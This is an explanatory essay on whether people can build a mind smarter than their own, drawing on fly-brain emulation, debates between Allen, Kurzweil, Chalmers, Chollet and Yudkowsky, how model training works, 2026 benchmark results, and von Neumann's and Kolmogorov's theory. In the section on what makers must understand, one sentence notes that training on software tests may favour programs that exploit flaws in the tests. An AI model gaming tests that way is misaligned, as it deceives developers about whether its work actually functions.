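A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the rest of the nervous system. Eon used a handful of them to control features such as turning and forward speed, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The engineers call the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. The brain model helps determine when the simulated fly turns or grooms, but the trained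 controllers produce its realistic walk. Eon accepts that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Eon lacked, among other things, a map of the brain joined to the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) provided one in September. The 2025 preprint by Berg and colleagues describes 13 months of imaging with seven electron microscopes, followed by an estimated 44 person-years of proofreading. The map, called MaleCNS, contains 166,691 neurons, the most of any brain map so far. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse brain would take about 18,500 person-years to proofread.

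Even this connectome has gaps. The software detected 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but only 40% of the connections, about 125 million, run between two neurons that people have proofread. Januszewski and Jain give the 125 million figure as the number of connections in the map.

Within days of the release, programmers were posting videos of the fly brain playing the games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it had learned one track and could not play others. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote. He noted that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties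 of the cells.

### The digital sphinx

An experiment from August 2026 shows how little a realistic animation can prove. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) linked the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. Sensory signals from the fly's body went into the worm's neurons. The researchers placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs and trained it by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a reward. The simulated fly walked very realistically.

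No worm brain contains instructions for moving six legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. A flexible enough network can learn to turn many patterns of activity into walking, even patterns unrelated to a fly. The researchers call their creation biologically meaningless and warn that similar models are easy to overinterpret. Reviewers for the journal eLife found the evidence for this basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analyses and a fuller description of the methods.

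The same caution applies when the connectome comes from the right species. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network laid out like the fly's connectome and trained to move a fly's body. The network learned from fewer examples than networks with other layouts, so the wiring seems useful for control. But a trained network that walks well may still work quite differently from the fly's brain.

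One way to tell the difference is to replace the connectome with a wrong one. If the body walks just as well, the correct wiring does not explain the walking. Shiu's model passed a check of this kind, the shuffling test. Another way is to silence the same neurons in the model and the animal and see whether behaviour changes in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests to become standard, because the field has no agreed criteria for judging an emulation.

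The problem would be worse for a human emulation. A simulated person might chat convincingly because a trained component had learned how people talk, while the emulated brain contributed almost nothing. Such a system could still be an intelligent machine, but it would not show that anyone had copied a mind.

### The neural code

Horgan's objection to uploading is that nobody has deciphered the neural code. A neuron might convey information by how often it fires, by the exact timing of its spikes, or only as part of a pattern across thousands of cells, and the rules might vary between brain regions or between people. If emulation required reading this code, we could have a complete connectome and still not know how to interpret it.

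The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about a future society of emulated people, has answered such doubts by comparing a brain to old software. A programmer can run an old program on a new computer without understanding how the program works, by writing an emulator that reproduces the old machine's basic operations. Likewise, someone who emulates a brain needs to know how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and which cells connect to which, but not what the signals mean.

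Work on the fly gives Hanson some support. Shiu and colleagues copied the fly's wiring and applied a crude rule to each cell, and the right motor neuron fired in the simulation, without anyone having to decode the language of the taste system. However, the comparison with software understates the difficulty, because a programmer can look up what a computer chip's instructions do, while neuroscientists are still working out what the many kinds of brain parts do. Berg and colleagues sorted the male fly's neurons into 11,691 types.

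Hanson also argues that an emulation could ignore most of a cell's chemistry. Brains evolved to process signals, he reasons, and a signal processor works reliably only if its signals are fairly independent of everything else inside it. This is plausible, but experiments will have to show which details an emulation can safely omit, and Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the field's central unresolved questions.

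The neural code matters wherever an emulation leaves out the muscles or the senses. Eon's engineers had to guess how a given firing rate in a steering neuron should affect the movement of the fly's legs. A model that extends from the sense organs to the muscles leaves engineers less to interpret. Horgan's objection is therefore much stronger against devices that would read or write thoughts in a living brain than against a complete emulation.

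### What uploading adds

A successful upload must also preserve the person's mind. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey, and better microscopes would not settle either question.

Some philosophers hold that a mind depends only on how its parts interact, in which case a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. Others, including John Searle, thought that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain. In their view, a simulated brain need not feel anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. Chalmers defends the first position with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, so her behaviour never changes. If she ended up without consciousness, it must either have vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded slowly while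 she kept insisting that she felt fine. Chalmers finds both less believable than her staying conscious throughout.

A separate problem is that even a conscious copy might be someone else. If a scanner left the original brain unharmed, an emulation could wake up with all of a man's memories while he was still sitting in the chair. The two could then have different experiences and disagree with each other, so it is hard to maintain that both are him, and the man in the chair seems to have the better claim. If the scanner destroyed his brain, the copy would have no rival, but it is not obvious why his death should turn the copy into him. For this reason, Chalmers thinks replacing the brain gradually is the safer way to upload. Some philosophers reply that strict survival matters less than the continuation of memories and character, which a copy could provide.

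A singularity does not depend on whether a person's mind carries over into an emulation, because the emulation can be as intelligent as the original either way. It need not even copy a particular person. A model that combined data from many brains would also suffice if it could think as well as they did. Consciousness would matter only if some kinds of intelligent behaviour required it, and an emulation without it would then observably fail at them.

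### Whether any obstacle is permanent

Recording the activity of a living brain is the obstacle most likely to be permanent. Zanichelli and colleagues expect severe physical constraints to keep recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Instruments that cover more of the brain usually provide less detail or speed, and a living animal cannot hold still for years. The brain's wiring, however, can be mapped in preserved tissue, which microscopes can image for as long as necessary.

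They propose to get round this by first collecting data on neural activity, wiring and molecules from the same individual small animals. Researchers would use these data to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply this knowledge to the preserved brains of larger animals. The survey's summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, with each project costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades. Januszewski and Jain, who build connectomes at Google, say only that modelling the human brain remains out of reach.

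These dates are very uncertain. Nobody knows whether rules learned from fly or fish brains will apply to human brains, and if memories depend on details that preservation destroys, scanning will not recover them. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress is only weak evidence that the task is impossible.

The record therefore supports premise 3 only in its weak form, that nobody can copy a human mind with present tools. Apart from mathematical arguments that no computer could ever reproduce a brain, the known obstacles are missing data, expense and uncertainty about which details matter. No one has yet collected complete recordings, wiring and chemistry from the same flies. If researchers had that data and still could not build a model that behaved like those flies, the strong form would gain real support,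 because there would be good reason to think that emulation leaves out something essential.

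## Whether building a mind requires copying or understanding one

According to premise 2, humans could make a smarter-than-human machine only by copying a mind or by understanding minds well enough to design one. The failures of brain simulation count against a singularity only if this premise is true. According to premise 4, humans cannot reach that understanding. In 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made the best-known case for something close to both premises.

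### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves were answering Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by about 2045. Kurzweil relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a long-running trend in which information technology improves exponentially. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves replied roughly as follows:

1. A singularity needs much better software as well as faster hardware, because today's programs on a faster computer would only give the same answers sooner.
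2. Nobody can write that software without first having a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. The more scientists learn about a complex natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.
4. Progress towards the software will therefore slow down just where Kurzweil needs it to speed up.

They called the effect in the third step the complexity brake, and their main example was the brain. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they wrote that the more closely we look at the brain, the more variation we find among neurons, so its structure becomes harder to understand as knowledge grows. They also argued that breakthroughs come at irregular intervals. AI Impacts lists neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, among their examples of discoveries that nobody could have scheduled.

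Later work on the fly brain, with its thousands of cell types, fits this description. But science does not always get more complicated as it advances. In 1953, for example, the structure of DNA suggested a simple way for cells to copy genes. AI Impacts also points out that Allen and Greaves measured neither how fast the science was moving nor how far it had to go, and without both figures nobody can say that the science will miss a particular date.

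For the incapacity argument, the second step matters more than the third. If software can become very capable without a science of cognition, the complexity brake could hold back neuroscience for centuries without slowing AI. Allen and Greaves partly anticipated this objection. They thought the same brake would slow attempts to build an equivalent of the brain from scratch, since AI research was also a complex field without steady exponential progress.

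### Kurzweil's reply

The blogger Al Fin (2011) reproduced parts of Kurzweil's response in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*. Kurzweil argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen believed, because the genome that contains its design is small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes about 750 million bytes in total. Kurzweil estimated that the design information takes up only tens of millions of bytes once the genome's many repeats are compressed.

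The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of every connection's destination would fill about 460 trillion bytes, 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. Kurzweil concluded that the wiring must be highly repetitive, with around a billion similar pattern-recognising circuits in the cortex.

*Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), a blog post written before the exchange with Allen, objects that the size of the starting instructions does not limit the complexity of what develops from them. Counting the transistors in a processor would not show how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. The objection is sound because cells, chemistry and experience all add to what the genome specifies, and short instructions can produce a result that is very hard to understand.

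But if a short recipe can produce something that complicated, people might build an intelligent system by writing a fairly simple starting design and letting it learn the rest from experience. Kurzweil noted that learning adds a great deal of information to a brain and can do the same for an AI system. He wanted neuroscience to suggest methods to engineers, and denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it. He also observed that much of AI had advanced with little insight into how the brain does similar things.

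Al Fin sided mostly with Allen but did not think the problem impossible. He expected it would take "a much smarter breed of human" to solve it.

### Modelling what nobody understands

The transhumanist writer Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the second step. He argued that scanners let people model systems they do not understand, so a detailed enough model of a brain would think even if nobody could explain how. Allen and Greaves answered this kind of argument with a comparison to birds, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* picked up. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

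Cannon agreed that a model needs the brain's function as well as its structure, and he hoped to get the function from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). That was a poor choice, because fMRI tracks changes in blood flow across regions that each contain many thousands of neurons. His general point is stronger, since Shiu and colleagues modeled the feeding response without a theory of how flies decide to eat.

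Chalmers gives a more careful version, which he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Humans will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that there will be human-level AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a ban intervenes.

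Chalmers supports the first premise, that the brain is a machine, by noting that every other organ appears to be one. For the second, that we will be able to emulate the brain, he argues that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and that science keeps getting better at simulating biological systems. The third, that such an emulation would be an AI, follows from his decision to measure intelligence by behaviour, because an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour.

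The appeal to physics shows only that emulation is possible in principle. A human brain contains more than 10²⁶ atoms, so storing a single byte about each would take over 100 trillion terabytes. Emulation becomes practical only if a model can leave out most of that detail, and nobody yet knows how much it can leave out. The claim that emulation will happen "before long" therefore depends on continued progress in neuroscience, which Allen and Greaves doubted.

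Another way to resist the argument is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that human thought does not consist of following explicit rules about symbols. Chalmers replies that even if Dreyfus is right, the brain could still be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, and people could build machines of that kind too. A more serious objection is that something non-physical, which nobody can reproduce, influences the brain's behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is not physical. He sees little evidence that it controls behaviour in a way a machine could not imitate, but he does not regard the question as settled.

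Even if the emulation argument succeeds, it leaves premise 2 intact, because emulation is a form of copying. At most, it shows that humans could copy a mind without a complete theory of how the mind works, which would count against premise 3.

### Why an emulation might not lead to a singularity

Chalmers relies on an "extendible method" to get from human-level AI to smarter-than-human AI, meaning a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that better sex would not produce more intelligent babies, so it is not obviously extendible.

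Brain emulation has a similar limit. Early emulations might be crude, and more accurate ones might be more intelligent, but greater accuracy stops adding intelligence once the copy matches the original.

An emulation could still help. Engineers might run it on faster hardware, have many emulations work together, or alter the copied brain to see whether it improved. Researchers could also study it in ways impossible with a living person and use what they learned to design other systems. Chalmers thinks emulation would probably speed up the search for an extendible method in these ways, but could not produce smarter-than-human AI on its own.

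Engineers could upload a person and still fail to start a singularity, which also weakens the argument by analogy.

Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run the process for longer. Since nothing seems to make the human level a stopping point, he finds two possible objections not very plausible: that humans are already at a peak of possible intelligence, and that their ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at the human level.

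The New Atlantis, reporting on a 2009 talk by Chalmers, objected that people must first identify the "computable function" of intelligence, the rule that turns what an intelligent system perceives into what it does. The reporter asked how else people would find this function if they could neither find it in the brain nor engineer it directly.

### How training works

Training is one answer to that question, because a computer can search for the function and the people who set up the search do not need to know what it will find.

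Engineers choose an architecture, which determines the kinds of calculation a model performs but not the values of its parameters. They also choose an objective, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from what they want. The computer runs the model on some examples, measures the error, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It then repeats these steps with more examples.

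A model with a single parameter shows how one adjustment works. Suppose the model predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in miles by a number w, and suppose w starts at 1. The training data contain a two-mile trip that cost $6. The model predicts 1 × 2 = $2, which is $4 too low. A common measure of error is the square of the difference:

E = (2w − 6)² = (−4)² = 16

The slope of E shows how quickly the error changes as w changes. By the rules of calculus, it is

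dE/dw = 2 × 2 × (2w − 6) = 4 × (−4) = −16

The slope is negative, so increasing w will reduce the error. The computer multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from w:

new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The model now predicts a fare of $3.60, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to 5.76. A second step brings w to 2.28, and after ten steps it is about 2.99. Nobody entered the rate of $3 a mile, but w is approaching it because it fits the trip.

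Large models are trained by the same procedure, applied to billions of parameters or more. An efficient method called backpropagation calculates all the slopes together. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The usual error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. If that was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the error is 2.30. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.2 reduces the error to 1.61.

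Developers then often continue with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. For a programming task, developers can use an automatic test to check which attempts succeeded, which provides feedback without anyone having to write a correct solution.

Training sets a network's parameters but does not explain how they work. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, a method nobody had programmed into it. Researchers have no comparably complete account of how any large language model works.

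### What the makers have to understand

Engineers who train a mind still need understanding, but mostly of the training process rather than the mind. They need an architecture that can represent a good solution and that the computer can adjust efficiently, and they need to know how to keep the adjustments stable. In the taxi example, a learning rate of 0.3 would move w from 1 to 5.8 and raise the squared error from 16 to about 31. Further steps would increase the error even more.

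Developers also have to choose an objective that matches what they want. If a company rewards a model for passing software tests, training may favour a program that exploits flaws in the tests over one that works. Finding such failures and collecting suitable data both take skill.

Neuroscience contributed some early ideas. The units in an artificial neural network descend from a simplified model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. But that model is so simple that borrowing it hardly seems to count as copying a human mind or understanding one.

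A defender of premise 2 might answer that language models copy minds in another way, because they learn from what people have written. Without human writing, developers would indeed have had far less to train these models on. But if learning from people's writing counts as copying, the evidence for premise 3 no longer supports it, because the difficulties of scanning neurons and measuring synapses do not prevent anyone from training a model on text. The defender would then need a new argument that this kind of copying cannot reach human-level intelligence.

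### What trained systems could do by late 2026

Some of the clearest results come from mathematics. FrontierMath is the research institute Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of a corrected set of 43 (97.6%). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

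The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The rise from about 5% to nearly all of the problems is far too large for these corrections alone to explain, though solving problems that someone else has chosen is only part of a mathematician's work.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best AI score when the test was released in March 2026 was about 0.5%.

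In September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the information it receives. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% on a second harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The gap of 37 percentage points shows how much the harness can matter, but even the lower score is a large improvement on March. The foundation did not claim that Astra had human-level general intelligence.

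METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put such progress on a single scale. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that skilled humans typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in minutes, but it fails at half of the tasks of that length.

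METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in 2025). METR's later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR gave a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

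### How much the time horizon measures

METR's chart has been very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. But its tasks cover only programming and AI research, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), so the chart does not show how much human work in general a model can do.

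*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises much faster beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the trend overstates early progress and understates later progress.

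As a commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out, a 50% success rate can be very useful to a researcher who checks every result and keeps the good ones, but it would be a disaster in a product that sends its output straight to customers.

Ordinary work seems to be harder for AI than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data like these as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. The comparison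 is rough, since OpenAI and METR used different tasks and models. But OpenAI's success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so practical ability was growing as well, from a lower level.

METR tried to deal with some of these problems in new results it published in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

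The models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America suggests this is because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. It works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

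### LeCun's and Marcus's doubts

Some prominent researchers deny that large language models are on the way to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls them "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a machine should learn how the world works by predicting what it will perceive, for example in video, and then use that knowledge to plan.

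Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks learn patterns in their training data and become unreliable when a situation differs too much from those patterns. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He was sceptical of METR's chart from the start, and wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that it "hardly makes sense". In September 2026 he disputed claims that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

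The evidence partly supports both critics and partly counts against them. If trained systems could not cope with anything unfamiliar, Astra should not have done so well on games whose rules it had to discover. But although it did well on those games and in mathematics, it was poor at designing tests, which METR's own staff do routinely. A person who could solve 42 of the 43 problems in Tier 4 would probably not have such uneven abilities.

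Even if LeCun is right, premise 2 may be false. His alternative is also a trained system, whose engineers would choose an architecture and an objective, then let the machine learn from what it perceives, without copying a brain or working out in advance what it will know. Marcus's position is more favourable to premise 2, because people would have to design the symbolic part of his hybrid systems and might need a better theory of reasoning to do so. But a theory good enough to design that part could fall far short of explaining the human mind.

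None of the systems tested so far refutes premise 2. They are not more intelligent than humans overall, and OpenAI reports that people remain central to its research, so the systems have not started a chain of improvement on their own. At least for programming and mathematics, the results do contradict the second step of Allen and Greaves's argument, that highly capable software would first require a deep science of cognition. Engineers have built software that solves very hard mathematical problems even though that science does not yet exist.

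A defender of premise 2 can point to the weakness in judgement. Training needs an objective, and people may not be able to write one for good scientific taste or sound philosophical reasoning until they understand what these consist of. If so, understanding would still be necessary, though for writing the objective rather than designing the machine.

But people can often recognise good work without being able to define it. METR's staff had no formula for a useful test, yet they could tell that the models had not produced one. Developers already train models on human ratings, by having people compare outputs and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and experts make mistakes, so progress on judgement may lag well behind progress in mathematics. Premise 2 holds only if models cannot learn good judgement from such ratings or from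 the eventual success or failure of the work, and nobody has shown that they cannot.

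## Whether a mind can make something smarter than itself

According to the argument from the maker, no mind can make a mind greater than itself. If that is true, engineers can never make a mind that surpasses their own, whether they copy a brain, design a mind or train one. Evolution counts against the intuition behind this principle, and Alexander's proof of a similar principle applies only to idealised machines. But the principle might have other support, such as the historical record and theorems about information.

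### Billions of trials

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, pointed out in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. If one person could do this in a lifetime, he wrote, "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred". He concluded that a superhuman AI would be no more able than a person to develop something greater than itself.

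A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, which quotes this passage, objected that the same reasoning would rule out solving any problem that nobody has solved yet. By 1900, billions of people had lived and died without building a powered aeroplane, and the Wright brothers flew one three years later. Chollet's count of trials is also far too high, because very few of those billions seriously tried to build an artificial mind. Most of them lived before computers existed, and organised research on AI began only in the 1950s.

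Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argued that the range of human ability is weak evidence for the range of possible ability, because all humans have much the same brain. Einstein's brain was neither 100 times larger than other people's nor 10,000 times faster. He compared inferring a limit on all minds from the smartest human to inferring that humans cannot walk on the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees have not built rockets.

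He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. In 2017, it learned the board game Go well enough to beat the world's best players after three days of playing against itself, without any records of human games. No person could reinvent the whole art of Go alone and reach that level. The result shows that one machine can sometimes do what no person could do alone, but it does not prove that a program could do the same for the design of AI, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

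### One brain and a civilisation

Chollet is probably right that a person working alone cannot design an intelligence greater than their own. But one person could not make most modern machines either, so this limit has little to do with minds in particular.

Chollet emphasises how much people depend on their surroundings. He notes that children who grow up outside human society do not acquire normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He wrote that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, over a very long time.

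He therefore accepts, contrary to the incapacity argument, that humans may eventually make artificial brains more intelligent than any one human. But he rejects the next step, in which one of those brains makes a better one by itself.

This rejection relies on a doubtful comparison between the AI and a lone person. An AI can read what civilisation has written, use its tools and run as many copies of itself as the hardware allows. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky adds that natural selection did not adapt people to building AI. A machine could be specialised for programming, think faster and connect directly to its tools, and he sees no reason why it should not get more done than human civilisation.

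He also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum under four chess masters. A group's ability does not grow in proportion to its size, presumably because speech is such a slow way to share thoughts. Chess probably exaggerates this effect, because one good player can plan a whole game. Teamwork helps much more in building a computer, which takes thousands of different skills and a great deal of equipment.

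The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, including the point that people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. But he argued that scientific progress has been accelerating because people use each advance to make more advances. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. Even simulated people of average intelligence would speed up discovery if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough. On this view, a group can keep extending what it can make without any member becoming smarter.

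There is very little historical evidence on whether a civilisation, rather than a person, can make something smarter than itself. There has been only one trial with computers, and it is still going on.

### Whether makers must understand what they make

Another version of the argument is that a mind cannot fully understand a mind as complex as itself, and so cannot design one, let alone a greater one. Information theory gives this some support. A memory of n bits can be in any of 2ⁿ states, so an exact record of its state generally takes n bits. A mind with n bits of memory that stored such a record of another mind's equally large memory would have no room left to think about it. A shorter record is possible only if the recorded memory contains regular patterns.

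No one could memorise a complete description of a human brain, since a list of its connections alone would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But people routinely make things that none of them fully understands. The engineers who design an airliner's wing need to know the engine's weight and thrust but not the shape of every blade inside it. Each specialist understands one part in detail and relies on a summary of the rest.

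People can also write things down. In his 1948 paper *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann explained how Turing had overcome a similar limit for machines. Turing proved that a single machine can do whatever any other machine can do, even one twice its size and complexity, if someone gives it a description of the other machine on a long enough tape. It looks up the relevant line, carries out one step, writes down the result and looks up the next line, so it never has to hold the whole larger machine at once. A person with enough paper could do the same, though very slowly and perhaps without knowing what the larger machine was for.

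Training reduces the need for understanding still further, because engineers have to understand the training process but not the parameters that it produces.

The comprehension argument is stronger against a machine that tries to improve itself by studying its own design. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) notes that people can read the source code in their DNA but do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would need to be to understand itself. If more intelligent systems are also more complicated, understanding themselves might get harder as fast as their ability grew. But a machine could avoid most of this difficulty by improving the methods used to train its successors.

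### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann took seriously the idea that a maker must be more complicated than its product. If machine A can build machine B, it seems that A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to read it and carry it out. A would then be more complicated than B, and each generation would be simpler than the one before.

In lectures published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, John von Neumann observed that organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. To him this seemed just as obvious as the opposite idea, that a machine can only build things simpler than itself.

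To resolve the conflict, he described a machine that can reproduce. It floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, and works as follows:

- Unit A reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- Unit B copies any description.
- Unit C controls the other two. It has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
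- A, B and C together make up machine D. An engineer writes a description of D and inserts it into D, and the result is machine E.

When E runs, unit A builds a new D from the description, unit B copies the description, and unit C puts the two together to make a second E. The description covers only D, and B copies it without having to interpret it. Von Neumann thus avoided needing an endless series of descriptions, each containing a description of itself.

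If the engineer also adds a description of another machine, F, then E will produce both a copy of itself and an F. A chance change to the description of F does not stop E from reproducing, so its descendants inherit the change and build something different. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation in a gene.

John von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, they can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

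Von Neumann's construction refutes the claim that a maker must be more complex than its product, but it does not settle whether people can make something more intelligent than themselves. By complexity he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, but he said that nobody yet knew how to define or measure it, and he used the number of parts only as a crude substitute. Humans are above his threshold in that they have children, but having children does not require designing a mind. Kelly's suggestion that a maker needs a certain level of intelligence could therefore still be true, and von Neumann's estimate does not indicate what that level would be.

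Von Neumann also pointed out that unit A needs a correspondingly longer description to build something larger and more complex than itself. In his reservoir, the extra complexity in that description has to come from an engineer or a series of accidents.

### The limit on information

Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the shortest way to produce it is usually to list the results.

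Now suppose that a program of length L, with no input and no source of randomness, prints x. Then

K(x) ≤ L + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language used to measure complexity but not on x. If the program is an AI and x is the code of its successor, the successor can hardly be more complex than the AI. The same limit applies to later generations, apart from a few extra bits to specify which generation one means.

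The conclusion that a mind with no contact with the outside world cannot make a smarter one follows only if greater intelligence always requires greater Kolmogorov complexity. Chess is a clear counterexample to that assumption.

A short program could play chess perfectly by working through every possible continuation. It scores each finished game as 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, then works backwards. A position where White is to move gets the highest score among the positions one move later, and a position where Black is to move gets the lowest. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between outcomes worth 1 and −1, so the move is worth −1. After the second, Black can choose between 1 and 0, so the move is worth 0. White should play the second move and accept the draw.

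A programmer who played chess badly could write, in a few pages, a program that calculates every possible line of play. The rules can force every game to end, so with enough time and memory the program would finish its calculation. It would then never lose from a position where a loss could be avoided, however intelligent its opponent.

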